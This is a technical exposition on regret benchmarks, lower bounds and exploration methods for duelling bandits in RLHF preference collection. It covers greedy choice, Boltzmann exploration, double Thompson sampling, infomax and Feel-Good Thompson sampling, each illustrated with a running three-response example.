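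The benchmarks disagree for three other responses, X, Y and Z, where X beats Y 80% of the time, Y beats Z 70% of the time and Z beats X 60% of the time. There is no Condorcet winner, and all three tie for Copeland winner with one win each. X is the Borda winner because of its large win over Y. The Nash policy chooses X with probability 1/3, Y with probability 1/6 and Z with probability 1/2, so it favors Z even though Z has a lower Borda score than X. A learner that always shows X would have no Borda regret, but an opponent that always shows Z would beat it 60% of the time. Whether real preferences contain such cycles is an empirical question, but we must choose a benchmark before we can define regret.

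A Borda winner also depends on which other responses are in the list. If X beats each of Y and Z 51% of the time and Y beats Z 90% of the time, X is the Condorcet winner but Y is the Borda winner. Without Z, X wins by both definitions. This is a drawback for language models, because the candidates are usually whatever responses the model happened to generate.

### How much regret is unavoidable

An algorithm's regret depends on the true rewards, which neither the learner nor the theorist knows. Worst-case regret is the largest expected regret over all the reward functions or preference matrices that the theory allows. Bayesian regret is the expected regret averaged over reward functions drawn from the learner's prior, its beliefs before seeing any comparisons.

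Suppose the learner has independent normal beliefs about the three rewards, with means of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0. If it always shows A twice, its actual regret is 0.5 per round, because C's reward is really 1.0. Its worst-case regret is 1 per round if any rewards between 0 and 1 are possible. Its Bayesian regret is about 0.28, because under these beliefs the best of the three responses has an average reward of about 0.78. A worst-case bound also limits Bayesian regret under any prior that the theory allows, since an average can't exceed the maximum. A Bayesian bound doesn't limit worst-case regret, so it is less useful to someone who thinks the prior might be badly wrong.

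A lower bound states how much regret every reasonable algorithm must have. Yue and colleagues proved one proportional to (K/ε)·log T, where ε is the margin between a better response and a worse one. Komiyama and colleagues later found the exact constant for average regret when a Condorcet winner exists. As T grows, the regret must be at least

log T × Σ_i min_j (Δ_i + Δ_j) / (2·d(P(i, j), 1/2))

The sum runs over every response i except the best, and the minimum over the responses j that beat i. The function d is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability P(i, j) and a fair coin, so it measures how much one comparison reveals. The bound applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every allowed matrix. This excludes a learner that shows C twice in every round without testing whether C is best.

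For the running example, the bound is about 3.7 log T. Over a million rounds, it comes to about 51, which corresponds to roughly 460 comparisons of A with C and 320 of B with C. Another million rounds would add less than 3. The formula also implies that B should be compared with C rather than with A. Ruling out B by comparing it with A would add more than 60 times as much regret, because A and B are closely matched and neither is the best.

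The logarithmic bound holds for a fixed preference matrix as T grows. If we instead fix T and choose the worst preference matrix for that T, regret must be at least proportional to √(KT). If every other response trails the best by the same small margin ε, telling them apart from the best takes about K/ε² comparisons. With a smaller T, the learner can't reliably find the best response and loses about ε per round. The worst margin is therefore around √(K/T), which gives a total regret of about √(KT). For three responses and a million rounds, that is about 1,700 up to a constant, against 51 for the running example. The two figures are consistent because the worst-case margin here is less than 0.002, while C's smallest margin is 0.122. With many prompts, some will have two nearly equal best responses, which makes a bound that depends on the smallest margin almost useless.

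Changing the benchmark or the assumptions about the rater changes these rates. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha et al., 2020) proves that regret against the Borda winner must grow at least in proportion to K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) when the preference matrix can change from round to round. With three responses and a million rounds, that is about 14,000, again up to a constant. Weak regret's constant limit also depends on a stable rater. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) gives an upper bound proportional to √(KT·log K) for changing preferences, though a tighter bound may be possible.

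### Regret under a KL penalty

In RLHF the goal is usually not to produce the highest-reward response every time, because the KL penalty makes it costly to move away from the reference model. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, define the value of a policy π as

J(π) = average reward of π − (1/η) · KL(π, π_ref)

and the regret of a round as J(π*) − J(π), where π* is the policy with the highest J. The best policy is now a random one.

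Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probability 1/3 each, and η = 1. The best policy then writes A 28% of the time, B 25% and C 46%. Its KL-regularised regret is zero by definition, but its ordinary reward regret is 0.29 in every round. A policy that always writes C, the best answer, has no ordinary regret, but its KL-regularised regret is 0.77 per round. Leaving the reference model unchanged is far better by this measure, with a regret of only 0.036. With η = 10, the KL penalty is much weaker. The best policy writes C 99% of the time, and always writing C has a KL-regularised regret of only about 0.001.

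This regret has a different zero, so its size can't be compared with the others. It also responds differently to mistakes. Without a penalty, a tiny error in the estimated rewards can put the wrong response on top, and the learner then loses the whole gap between that response and the best one in every round. With a penalty, the same error shifts the policy's probabilities only slightly. When the learner observes rewards directly, Wang and colleagues show that the regret of a round is at most η times an average squared error in the estimated reward. With η = 1, an error of 0.1 everywhere would add at most 0.01 to the regret in each round. If the squared error falls in proportion to 1/t after t rounds, the total grows like log T, regardless of the margin between the best response and the others. This logarithmic bound is a much weaker result than a logarithmic bound on ordinary regret over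 the same worst-case matrices would be, and the √(KT) bound rules the latter out.

Wang and colleagues also define a version without rewards, in which the benchmark is the Nash policy of a game that applies the KL penalty to both players. A policy's regret is then the value of the game minus the policy's value against its strongest opponent. In both versions with comparisons, the sum counts only the policy that chooses the first response of each pair, so a bad second response adds nothing to the regret. This omission is harmless when a paid annotator reads the second response, but when a user reads it, the regret leaves out part of the harm.

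## Why not always pick the response with the highest estimated quality?

Once a company has finished collecting comparisons, it should adopt the response with the highest average reward under the posterior. If it follows this rule while still collecting them, it can do very badly, because it may never test a response whose low estimate is based on little or no data.

### From comparisons to a posterior

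By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a set of rewards r is proportional to its prior density times the Bradley–Terry probability of every result so far:

p(r | data) ∝ p(r) × ∏ 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_winner − r_loser)))

With yes/no outcomes and a Beta prior, updating only meant adding one to a count. That doesn't work here, because a normal prior multiplied by a logistic curve has no standard formula. A computer can integrate the product numerically for two or three responses, but not for a reward model with thousands of parameters.

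The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, derives it for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Adapted to comparisons, the method first finds the most probable weights and then computes their precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix:

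G = G₀ + Σ p(1 − p) · v vᵀ

Here G₀ is the precision of the prior, v is the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins.

In the running example, suppose for simplicity that the learner knows A's reward is 0.5. Its belief about C has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.0. If C now beats A, the peak of the new posterior is where

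r − 0.2 = 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−(r − 0.5)))

The left side is how far the estimate has moved from the prior mean, and the right side is the probability that C would have lost. The solution is about 0.66, where p is 0.54. The comparison therefore adds 0.54 × 0.46, or about 0.25, to a precision of 1, and the standard deviation falls to 0.90. If C loses instead, its estimate falls to about −0.14, with the same standard deviation. Numerical integration gives means of 0.67 and −0.16, so the approximation is good enough here.

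The prior matters a lot with so little data. Without it, the best-fitting reward for C after a single win would be infinite. The prior also determines how quickly the learner's estimates change. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, one comparison adds at most 0.25 to the precision of a reward gap. That is a lot for C, which starts with a precision of 1, but the gap between A and B starts with a precision of 50, so halving its variance takes about 200 comparisons.

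### Uncertainty in a neural reward model

Nobody can compute the full matrix G for a network with billions of parameters. Verma and colleagues approximate the network with a linear model that uses the network's gradients at its initial weights as features. They use these features to compute a matrix similar to G, which gives a variance for the difference in reward between any two responses.

A cruder and more common approach is an ensemble. The learner trains several networks on the same comparisons from different random starting weights, and treats each one as a draw from the posterior. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) used ten small networks that took their input from the frozen Gemini Nano model. Training could make all ten produce the same estimates even for responses unlike any in the data, so the loss penalizes each network for moving away from its own starting weights. Each network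 starts as a draw from the prior, and the penalty keeps training from changing it more than the comparisons justify.

Asghari and colleagues use a more explicit version called randomized prior functions. Each of their 100 ensemble members adds the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the comparisons. The trained network learns to cancel out the random output on familiar kinds of response but not on unfamiliar ones, so the members disagree about those. A separate network supplies the point estimate. Together, these networks add well under 5% to the model's nine billion parameters.

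Both designs are epistemic neural networks, which take an extra input, called an epistemic index, along with the prompt and response. Each value of the index gives a different reward function. In an ensemble, the index is the member's number. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that needs less computation, the epinet, which is a small network attached to a large one. The epinet also combines a trainable part with a fixed random part. According to *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022), a network with an epinet can outperform very large ensembles with a small fraction of the computation.

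None of these methods computes the true posterior. Osband and colleagues prove that training an epinet can reproduce exact Bayesian linear regression as the number of index dimensions grows, but they call this a "sanity check", and real reward models aren't linear. Small ensembles also represent low probabilities poorly. With ten equally weighted members, a possibility that should have a probability of 1% gets either 10% or zero.

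### Testing the uncertainty

Averaged over the learner's beliefs about C, the probability that C beats A is about 0.44. A learner that was certain C's reward is 0.25 would also predict 0.44. Any test that scores predictions one comparison at a time will rate the two learners equally, even though the first still has a great deal to learn about C.

The two learners differ in their joint predictions. Suppose two raters each compare C with A. The certain learner gives C a probability of 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.19, of winning both times. The uncertain learner gives 0.23, because a first win would raise its estimate of C, and it would then give C a probability of about 0.53 of winning again. The true probability of two wins is 0.39. If C does win twice, the uncertain learner does better because it gave that outcome a higher probability.

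Dwaracherla and colleagues ran a test of this kind on reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons. The ensemble and an ordinary point-estimate model predicted single comparisons about equally well, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several comparisons jointly. The comparisons came from a simulated rater, so the result doesn't show that the ensemble's uncertainty would be as accurate for real people.

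Joint predictions also matter across different responses. In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Of the pairs available from sixteen candidates, the predicted result varied least across the ensemble for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" against "Neutral." Estimates of how good "Positive." is could vary widely across an ensemble even if every member predicts that the two wordings are about equally good. A learner with only a separate error bar for each response would miss that the estimates move together, and might pay a rater to compare two versions of the same answer.

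### The right rule for the last choice

Once data collection is over, the expected reward from adopting a response is its posterior mean, however wide the distribution around it. In the running example, the means are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, so the posterior-mean policy adopts A. Under the posterior, C has a 38% chance of being better than A, but it could also be far worse, and its mean is 0.3 lower. Using Thompson sampling for this last choice would reduce expected reward by about 0.13, because it would often pick C and sometimes B, with no later round in which to use what was learned.

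Dwaracherla and colleagues apply this rule when they finish with best-of-N, whichever method chose the comparisons.

Adopting A is the best choice given the learner's beliefs, even though C is better, with a true reward of 1.0. If those beliefs are well founded, no other rule would do better on average. This argument assumes that the goal is to maximize average reward. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a terrible answer would have even more reason to choose A. The argument also assumes that no later decision depends on what the learner finds out from this one, which is false while the learner is still collecting comparisons.

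### The wrong rule for collecting data

Now suppose the learner shows the two responses with the highest posterior means in each round. It shows A and B every time and loses 0.55 per round. After 1,000 rounds it has lost 550 and still hasn't tested C.

More data doesn't help, because comparisons between A and B give information only about the gap between them. The learner starts equally unsure about both, so their estimates can move apart but always add up to 0.9. B could fall below C's 0.2 only if A rose above 0.7, an estimated gap of more than 0.5. The true gap is 0.1, and with this prior the standard deviation of the estimate around that value never exceeds about 0.07. In practice the learner shows A and B forever, and its belief about C never changes.

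Showing A twice is hardly an improvement, since it costs 0.5 per round and teaches the learner nothing at all.

The gambler who got stuck on the worst lever learned what that lever paid, but this learner finds out only that A is slightly better than B, not how good A is.

### What one comparison is worth

One way to value a test of C against A is to calculate how much it is expected to raise the best posterior mean. Before the comparison, the best is A's 0.5. If C beats A, C's posterior mean rises to 0.66 and the learner adopts C, for a gain of 0.16. If C loses, the learner still adopts A and gains nothing. C has a 0.44 chance of winning, so the expected value of the comparison is about 0.44 × 0.16, or 0.07.

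The gain of 0.07 applies every time the adopted response is used later. By the learner's estimates, showing A and C instead of A and B lowers the pair's average reward by 0.10, from 0.45 to 0.35, for one round. The gain makes up for that loss after two answers. Learning C's reward exactly would be worth about 0.27, so a single noisy comparison provides roughly a quarter of the value of perfect information.

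One more comparison of A with B is worth nothing by this measure, because it can't change the learner's decision. If B wins, the estimated gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.09, and the learner still adopts A. B would have to win more than ten times in a row to change that. The comparison would still be very informative in the statistical sense, since A and B are so evenly matched that comparing them adds almost the maximum possible amount to the precision of the estimated gap.

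A calculation that looks only one comparison ahead can also undervalue a test. Suppose C's prior mean were −0.5 instead of 0.2. One win over A would raise C's mean only to about 0.10, still below A's, so the calculation would value the test at zero. Yet there would be a 16% chance that C was better than A, and three wins in a row would be enough to put C first.

Calculating the value of every comparison takes a lot of computation when there are many responses, because the learner has to work out a new posterior for each pair and each possible result. Stanford's slides describe a substitute that takes less computation, qEUBO, which picks the pair with the highest expected reward for the better of its two responses. If raters never make mistakes, this pair is also the best one by the one-step calculation. In the running example, the expected reward of the better response is 0.77 for A and C,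 0.71 for B and C, and 0.52 for A and B. The rule therefore picks A and C, so C is tested immediately even though it has the lowest mean.

### When greedy choice works anyway

The example above was set up so that greedy choice would fail, but bandit theorists have found conditions under which always choosing the highest estimate works well. The results below have no KL penalty (with one, the greedy policy is random). They also assume that the learner receives a noisy reward for the arm it chooses, which is more information than a comparison provides.

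*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that, when the set of possible reward functions is finite, greedy choice can fail exactly when there is a decoy. A decoy is an alternative reward function that gives its own best arm the correct reward, even though another arm is actually better. In the running example, rewards of 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C form a decoy. A is the best response under these rewards, and its true reward is also 0.5, so a learner that believes them can choose A forever without seeing evidence that they are wrong.

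The proof that a decoy causes failure follows this story closely. The greedy learner starts with one noisy observation of each arm. With some probability, the observation of C is near 0.2 and A's average stays near 0.5 from then on, so the learner never pulls C again. Even if that probability is tiny, the expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the chance of getting stuck is 1% and being stuck adds 0.5 to the regret each round, the expected regret is at least 5,000 after a million rounds.

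If there is no decoy, the regret of greedy choice grows only like log T. Slivkins and colleagues attribute little of this to greedy choice itself. Without a decoy, knowing an inferior arm's reward accurately is enough to show that it is inferior, so any algorithm succeeds if it avoids arms it already knows are inferior. If the learner in the example knew in advance that the best response has a reward of exactly 1.0, finding that A is worth 0.5 would rule A out.

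That knowledge wouldn't help a learner who sees only comparisons, because A beats B equally often whether their rewards are 0.5 and 0.4 or 1.0 and 0.9. The learner could keep believing that A is the perfect response. The theorem doesn't cover the duelling case because it excludes feedback without a reward, but in this example at least, comparisons make it easier to get stuck.

#### Varied contexts

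Variation in the contexts can do the exploring for the learner. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, consider two arms, each with its own unknown vector of weights. An arm's reward is the sum of the context's features multiplied by these weights, plus noise. Their condition, covariate diversity, is that for some λ₀ > 0 and every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

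E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ]

is at least λ₀, where X is the context. In words, if we cut the contexts in half through the origin in any direction, those on each side still vary in every direction.

Suppose half of all prompts call for a short answer, coded +1, and half for a long one, coded −1. There are two response styles, and each style's reward is its own weight times the code. Whichever style looks better on the +1 prompts must look worse on the −1 prompts. Greedy choice therefore uses each style on half the prompts, even if its estimates are badly wrong, and the results correct the estimates. Bastani and colleagues prove that when prompts vary in this way and some standard technical conditions hold, greedy regret grows like log T, the best possible rate. They extend the result to yes/no outcomes with logistic probabilities.

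The condition rules out cases like C's, where an arm could look worse in every context. With more than two arms, or without covariate diversity, Bastani and colleagues can show only that greedy choice succeeds with some probability. They therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are converging as fast as they should, and explores if they aren't. They also cite a study by Bietti and colleagues in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. That suggests the conditions for failure are less common in practice than the theory might imply.

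Preference training, where each prompt comes with a fresh set of candidate responses, is closer to a version that Slivkins and colleagues analyse, in which all arms share one set of weights and a context lists the features of each arm. There is no decoy in this version if every arm's features vary enough, independently of the other arms. For example, a greedy learner might wrongly believe that worked examples make a response worse. If only one candidate ever contains a worked example, the learner avoids it and never corrects the mistake. But if every candidate contains one for some prompts, the learner has to pick one of them and observes a higher reward than it expected.

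This helps less when raters only compare responses. If both responses in a pair contain a similar worked example, its effect cancels out and the learner learns nothing about it. The guarantee also depends on p₀, the probability of the rarest context. The regret bound is proportional to 1/p₀, and p₀ would be tiny with natural-language prompts and sampled responses. The result also does not hold for every kind of shared reward function. When the learner knows only that similar responses to similar prompts have similar rewards, almost every problem has a decoy. A neural reward model is presumably somewhere between the two cases, so it is unclear which result is the better guide.

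#### Many good arms

Greedy choice can also succeed when there are so many good arms that missing the best one hardly matters. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems where the number of arms k is at least √T. Its greedy learner pulls every arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average reward so far.

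With only three arms, one unlucky result can make a greedy learner drop the only good one. With 1,000 arms whose average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten are within 0.01 of the maximum. Some of these will have unlucky results and be dropped, but at least one probably won't. For yes/no rewards, with k arms and T rounds, the greedy learner's regret is at most on the order of the larger of k and T/k, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds with 1,000 arms, both are 1,000, which matches the best possible rate. With 100,000 arms, trying each one once would take far too many rounds, so the learner should pick 1,000 at random and ignore the rest. For other kinds of reward, the proven bound is weaker, with T/√k in place of T/k.

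In simulations with normally distributed rewards, greedy choice on a random subset of arms had lower regret than every alternative, including Thompson sampling on a random subset. The other algorithms spent too many rounds checking arms that were probably mediocre. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) extends the argument to infinite and continuous sets of arms, and concludes that for many problems of realistic length, greedy choice is the best compromise between guarantees, performance and the computation required.

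A language model can supply many arms, but whether enough of them are close to the best depends on the prompt. For a request to rephrase an email, a hundred candidates probably include several that are about as good as any. Dwaracherla and colleagues argue for exploration using a different case, in which a model generates millions of ideas and one of them is ingenious. If greedy choice misses that idea because its estimated quality is too low, there is no comparable idea to pick instead, so the argument from many good arms doesn't apply.

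### Randomizing around a point estimate

Greedy choice can get stuck, and an obvious fix is to add randomness. Boltzmann exploration picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r̂/τ), where r̂ is the candidate's estimated reward and τ is the temperature. A high temperature makes all candidates about equally likely, while a temperature near zero makes the choice almost greedy. Boltzmann exploration needs only an ordinary reward model, not an ensemble.

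At a temperature of 0.1, the learner in the running example would draw A with probability 0.71, B with 0.26 and C with 0.04. If it draws two different responses for each comparison, C appears in about 13% of pairs, which is enough to discover C fairly soon. At a temperature of 0.05, C appears in fewer than 2% of pairs.

These probabilities depend only on the estimates, not on how certain the learner is about them. If the learner had already compared C with the others a million times and was certain that its reward was 0.2, it would still show C exactly as often as it does now, when it knows almost nothing about C. With three responses, this wastes few comparisons. But in a list of 100 where A has an estimate of 0.5 and the other 99 have estimates of 0.2, Boltzmann exploration tests each of the 99 equally often, even if 98 are known to be mediocre and only C is uncertain. Raising the temperature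 produces more tests of C, but each extra test of C comes with an average of 98 extra tests wasted on the others.

Dwaracherla and colleagues found that Boltzmann exploration was the best of the many rules they tried that use only a point estimate, though it did worse than double Thompson sampling with an ensemble. Low temperatures worked best for Boltzmann exploration, and using separate temperatures for the two responses in a pair didn't help.

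Following a single prompt through training shows how the two rules can end up with different answers. Given two responses to this prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 comparisons across all prompts, the reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still predicted that the second would win more often. The ensemble at times made the same mistake, but its uncertainty interval, two standard deviations either side of the prediction, always included the possibility that the first response was better, and double Thompson sampling later corrected the error. This prompt was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often Boltzmann exploration fails in this way.

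## How does Thompson sampling choose a pair, and what has been proved about it?

Thompson sampling chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the learner's current beliefs, so it would soon try C, which the posterior-mean policy never shows. But the rule doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because the learner must choose a pair of responses, and under any single draw of the rewards, the best pair is the best response shown twice. In the running example, the learner would show two copies of A in about 48% of rounds, B in 15% and C in 37%. Comparing a response with its own copy gives no information, so these percentages would never change, and the learner would keep losing an average of about 0.33 in every round.

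Double Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making a separate random draw for each of the two responses. The name refers to two quite different algorithms, one that draws win rates and one that draws reward functions, and they suit different purposes.

### Drawing win rates

In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016), the learner keeps a Beta distribution for the probability that one response beats another, for each pair of responses, and uses no reward model. Each distribution starts at Beta(1, 1), and the learner adds one to the winner's count after each comparison. Each round has four steps.

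1. The learner rules out likely losers. For each pair, it computes an upper confidence bound on the probability that i beats j, which is i's observed win rate plus √(α·log t / n). Here t is the number of the round, n is the number of times raters have compared the pair, and α is a constant above 0.5. If the bound is above 1/2, i might still beat j. The learner keeps only the responses that might beat the largest number of others.
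2. It draws a win rate for every pair and counts how many others each remaining response beats under these draws. The response with the most wins takes the first place, and the learner breaks ties at random.
3. It makes fresh draws for every other response against the one it has just chosen, and gives that response's own copy a win rate of exactly 1/2. The highest rate takes the second place. The learner skips any response with a lower confidence bound above 1/2, because the data already show that it beats the first one.
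4. It shows the pair to a rater and updates the count.

Exploration can eventually stop because the copy's win rate is fixed at 1/2. Suppose raters have compared each pair 50 times, and C has won 31 times against A and 32 times against B. If C is chosen first, A or B can be chosen second only if its sampled win rate against C is above 1/2. That happens about 7% of the time, and C is paired with its own copy the other 93%. After 200 comparisons of each pair with similar win rates, C is paired with its own copy more than 99.9% of the time.

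Step 1 helps when one response beats every other 50.1% of the time, while a runner-up loses narrowly to it but always beats the rest. With more than four responses, the runner-up would usually win the most draws in step 2, and the learner could keep it in first place for a long time. The confidence bounds eventually show that the runner-up doesn't beat every other response, but with α = 0.51 and a margin of 0.001, this takes more than eight million comparisons between the two. Wu and Liu found that in most practical settings the bounds seldom ruled out any response.

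The experiments compared double Thompson sampling with nine earlier algorithms on win rates between search engine ranking methods, using five methods at a time and averaging 500 runs. When one method beat all the others, double Thompson sampling had lower regret than all nine, including one whose regret has the best possible growth rate as T becomes large. It also performed well when feedback arrived late and in batches, as human labels usually do. When three methods tied for Copeland winner, its random tie-breaking made it explore all three, and one earlier algorithm did better. A version that breaks ties by estimated regret fixed this.

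### Drawing reward functions

Counts for each pair don't help when a language model writes new candidates for every prompt. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore draw a whole reward function from an epistemic neural network. The learner picks the candidate with the highest reward under that function, then draws another function and picks a second candidate the same way. If the two candidates are the same, it draws again until they differ. After 30 failed tries, it picks the second candidate uniformly at random.

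In one round of the running example, the first draw might give A 0.46, B 0.52 and C −0.30, so B takes the first place. The second might give A 0.58, B 0.41 and C 0.90, so C takes the second place. Over many draws, A is best with probability 0.48, B with probability 0.15 and C with probability 0.37. Because the two responses must differ, the learner shows A and C in about 63% of rounds, A and B in 22%, and B and C in 15%. C has the lowest mean, so a learner that always shows the two responses with the highest means would never include it, but Thompson sampling includes it in about 78% of queries.

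If C beats A in a single comparison, the probability that C is the best response rises from 0.37 to about 0.56, and if C loses, it falls to about 0.23. Each early result shifts this probability a lot because C's distribution is wide, so the learner soon finds out whether C is worth comparing further.

The drawback appears later, when the learner is nearly certain that C is best but still has to show something else next to it. Showing A adds 0.25 to the regret each round, and showing B adds 0.30, for as long as the process runs. Measured in win rates, showing A with C has an average regret of 0.061 per round, or 61,000 over a million rounds. The lower bound for the running example over the same period is only about 51.

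The limit of 30 tries can make this worse. If C is best in 99% of draws, all 30 tries give C about 74% of the time, and the learner then picks the second response at random. With 100 candidates, this would usually be a mediocre response that the learner had little reason to test. An ensemble can reach this point early because each draw picks one of its ten members. If all ten rank the same candidate highest, every try gives that candidate.

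This version is therefore poor at minimizing cumulative regret but sensible for gathering data from paid annotators, since every comparison can provide new information. This answers much of Liu and colleagues' objection that the 2024 experiments used an algorithm meant for cumulative regret.

### Choosing the most informative pair

Infomax, which Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested, uses the same posterior but chooses pairs specifically to gain information. For every pair of candidates, the learner computes the probability that one beats the other under each of 30 posterior draws, then picks the pair whose probabilities vary the most.

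In the running example, the variance is about 0.0432 for B and C, 0.0427 for A and C, and 0.0012 for A and B, so infomax narrowly picks B and C. B's mean is slightly closer to C's, and the Bradley–Terry curve is steepest where rewards are equal, so the same uncertainty about C moves the win probability slightly more. With only 30 draws, A and C would often come out ahead by chance. Both pairs test C, but infomax does not favor A even though A looks like the better response.

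Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax can use comparisons on responses already known to be bad. If C's prior mean were −3 instead of 0.2, with the same standard deviation of 1.0, C would have about one chance in 4,000 of being the best response. The variance for B and C would still be about 0.0026, twice that for A and B, so infomax would go on testing C, while double Thompson sampling would hardly ever show it. This may be why infomax learned quickly at first in their experiments and then fell behind.

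### Paying for information with regret

Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the value of information, so it isn't obvious why it should explore well. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, explain why it does in ordinary bandits by showing that its expected regret can be large only when the expected information gain about which arm is best is also large.

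Their measure of uncertainty is entropy. If arm a is the best one with probability p_a, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_a log p_a

It is zero when the learner is certain which arm is best and log K when all K arms are equally likely. The information gained in a round, I_t, is the expected fall in this entropy. The information ratio compares it with regret:

Γ_t = (expected regret in round t)² / I_t

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this as roughly the cost per bit of learning which action is best. The rest of the proof is short. By definition, the expected regret in a round is √(Γ_t · I_t). If Γ_t never exceeds some number Γ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

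total expected regret ≤ √(Γ · T · ΣI_t) ≤ √(Γ · H · T)

The last step holds because the learner can't remove more uncertainty than it had at the start.

It remains to bound the ratio, and this is where Thompson sampling matters. Because it picks each arm with the probability that the arm is best, its expected regret is an average, over arms, of how much the learner would raise its estimate of an arm on hearing that the arm was the best. In the running example, hearing that C was the best would raise the estimate of C from 0.2 to about 1.2, while the same news about A would hardly change its estimate. Most of the regret therefore comes from C. But if an arm's payout would look so different depending on whether the arm is best, then pulling it is a good way to find out. Russo and Van Roy turn this into an inequality and show that the ratio is at most K/2 when rewards lie within a range of width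 1. The regret is then at most

√(K · H · T / 2)

A gambler who gives three levers probabilities of 0.48, 0.15 and 0.37 of being the best has an entropy of about 1.0. The bound on Bayesian regret is then about 39 after 1,000 rounds and 1,230 after a million, so the average loss per round falls towards zero. If the gambler started out 98% sure of one lever and gave the others 1% each, the bound for a million rounds would be about 410. Because the bound is on Bayesian regret, prior knowledge reduces it only if that knowledge is correct. *A Bit Better?* (2021) later tightened the bound, showing that a different definition of information gain removes a factor proportional to √(log K).

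The theorem does not cover duels because it assumes that the learner can calculate its reward from what it observes, and a rater's choice between A and C doesn't reveal the reward of either. The general argument would still work for any method with a bounded information ratio, but showing two copies of A has positive expected regret and provides no information, which makes the ratio infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) comes closer by applying the ratio to yes/no outcomes whose probabilities follow the same logistic curve as in Bradley–Terry. Its learner still chooses only one action per round, so a proof for pairs has to account for the second response separately.

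### Logarithmic bounds for a fixed list

Wu and Liu proved the first regret bound for Thompson sampling in duelling bandits. They score each response by the share of the others that it beats more than half the time, so C scores 1, A scores 1/2 and B scores 0. The regret of a round is the highest score minus the average score of the pair, so choosing A and C gives a regret of 0.25. If the preference matrix is fixed and no two responses are tied, the total regret over T rounds with K responses grows at most in proportion to K²·log T.

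They also proved a sharper bound, proportional to K·log T + K²·log log T, for many problems without a Condorcet winner and for problems with one where each losing response has a single strongest opponent. When the learner picks a given losing response as the first of the pair, choosing its opponent is like an ordinary bandit problem played only in those rounds. There are only about log T such rounds, so the learner picks each of that response's weaker opponents about log log T times.

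With 100 responses and a million rounds, K²·log T is about 138,000 and the sharper expression is about 28,000. But both leave out constants, and the full version of the sharper bound has a term proportional to K³, which is a million for 100 responses. Closely matched responses also increase the bounds. For the running example with α = 0.51, the simpler bound is about 4,400 log T plus a constant, and over 90% of that coefficient comes from the close match between A and B. In the same units, no reasonable algorithm can do better than about 20 log T. Wu and Liu say their bounds are probably loose, and the low regret in their experiments supports this.

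### Why add optimism?

A learner has to share information between responses to handle new prompts and candidates. In 2020, Novoseller and colleagues proposed duelling posterior sampling, which applies posterior sampling to preference-based reinforcement learning, where one choice can affect the next. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024) say in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* that the method's regret bound requires finite sets of states and actions and does not extend easily to contextual duels.

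Thompson sampling itself can also be too slow to try the best arm, as Zhang (2021) shows in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* with an example of two arms and N possible reward functions. Arm 1 has a reward of 0.5 under every function. Arm 2 has a reward of 1 under the true function and at most 0.4 under the others. The learner starts with equal belief in each function. In each round, it draws the true function with probability 1/N and pulls arm 2. Otherwise it pulls arm 1 and learns nothing, because arm 1 has the same reward under every function. On average, it takes N rounds to try arm 2 for the first time.

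With a million functions and a million rounds, Thompson sampling's expected regret is at least 184,000. Other algorithms have a worst-case bound of about 5,300 for this problem, up to a constant. Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is still acceptable here, because it is averaged over a prior under which arm 2 is almost certainly worse. The example matters when the prior might be wrong.

Zhang's remedy, Feel-Good Thompson sampling, deliberately gives extra weight to reward functions that predict a high reward. After every round, in addition to the usual update from the data, the learner multiplies the weight of each function by exp(λ × the highest reward it predicts for that context), up to a cap. In the example, the true function predicts 1 and the others predict 0.5, so its weight grows relative to theirs by a factor of exp(0.5λ) per round. If λ is 1/√T, or 0.001, the learner first draws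 the true function after about 12,000 rounds instead of a million. This optimism also leads the learner to test functions that overestimate the reward, but it can correct those errors by pulling the arm, whereas it might never discover that a function underestimates the reward.

Li and colleagues adapt this to comparisons. The learner makes two independent draws and shows the best response under each, so the two responses may be the same. Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, the bonus also has to depend on a difference. When the learner updates the distribution for one of the two places, it gives a reward function a larger bonus the further that function scores its own best response above the response shown in the other place.

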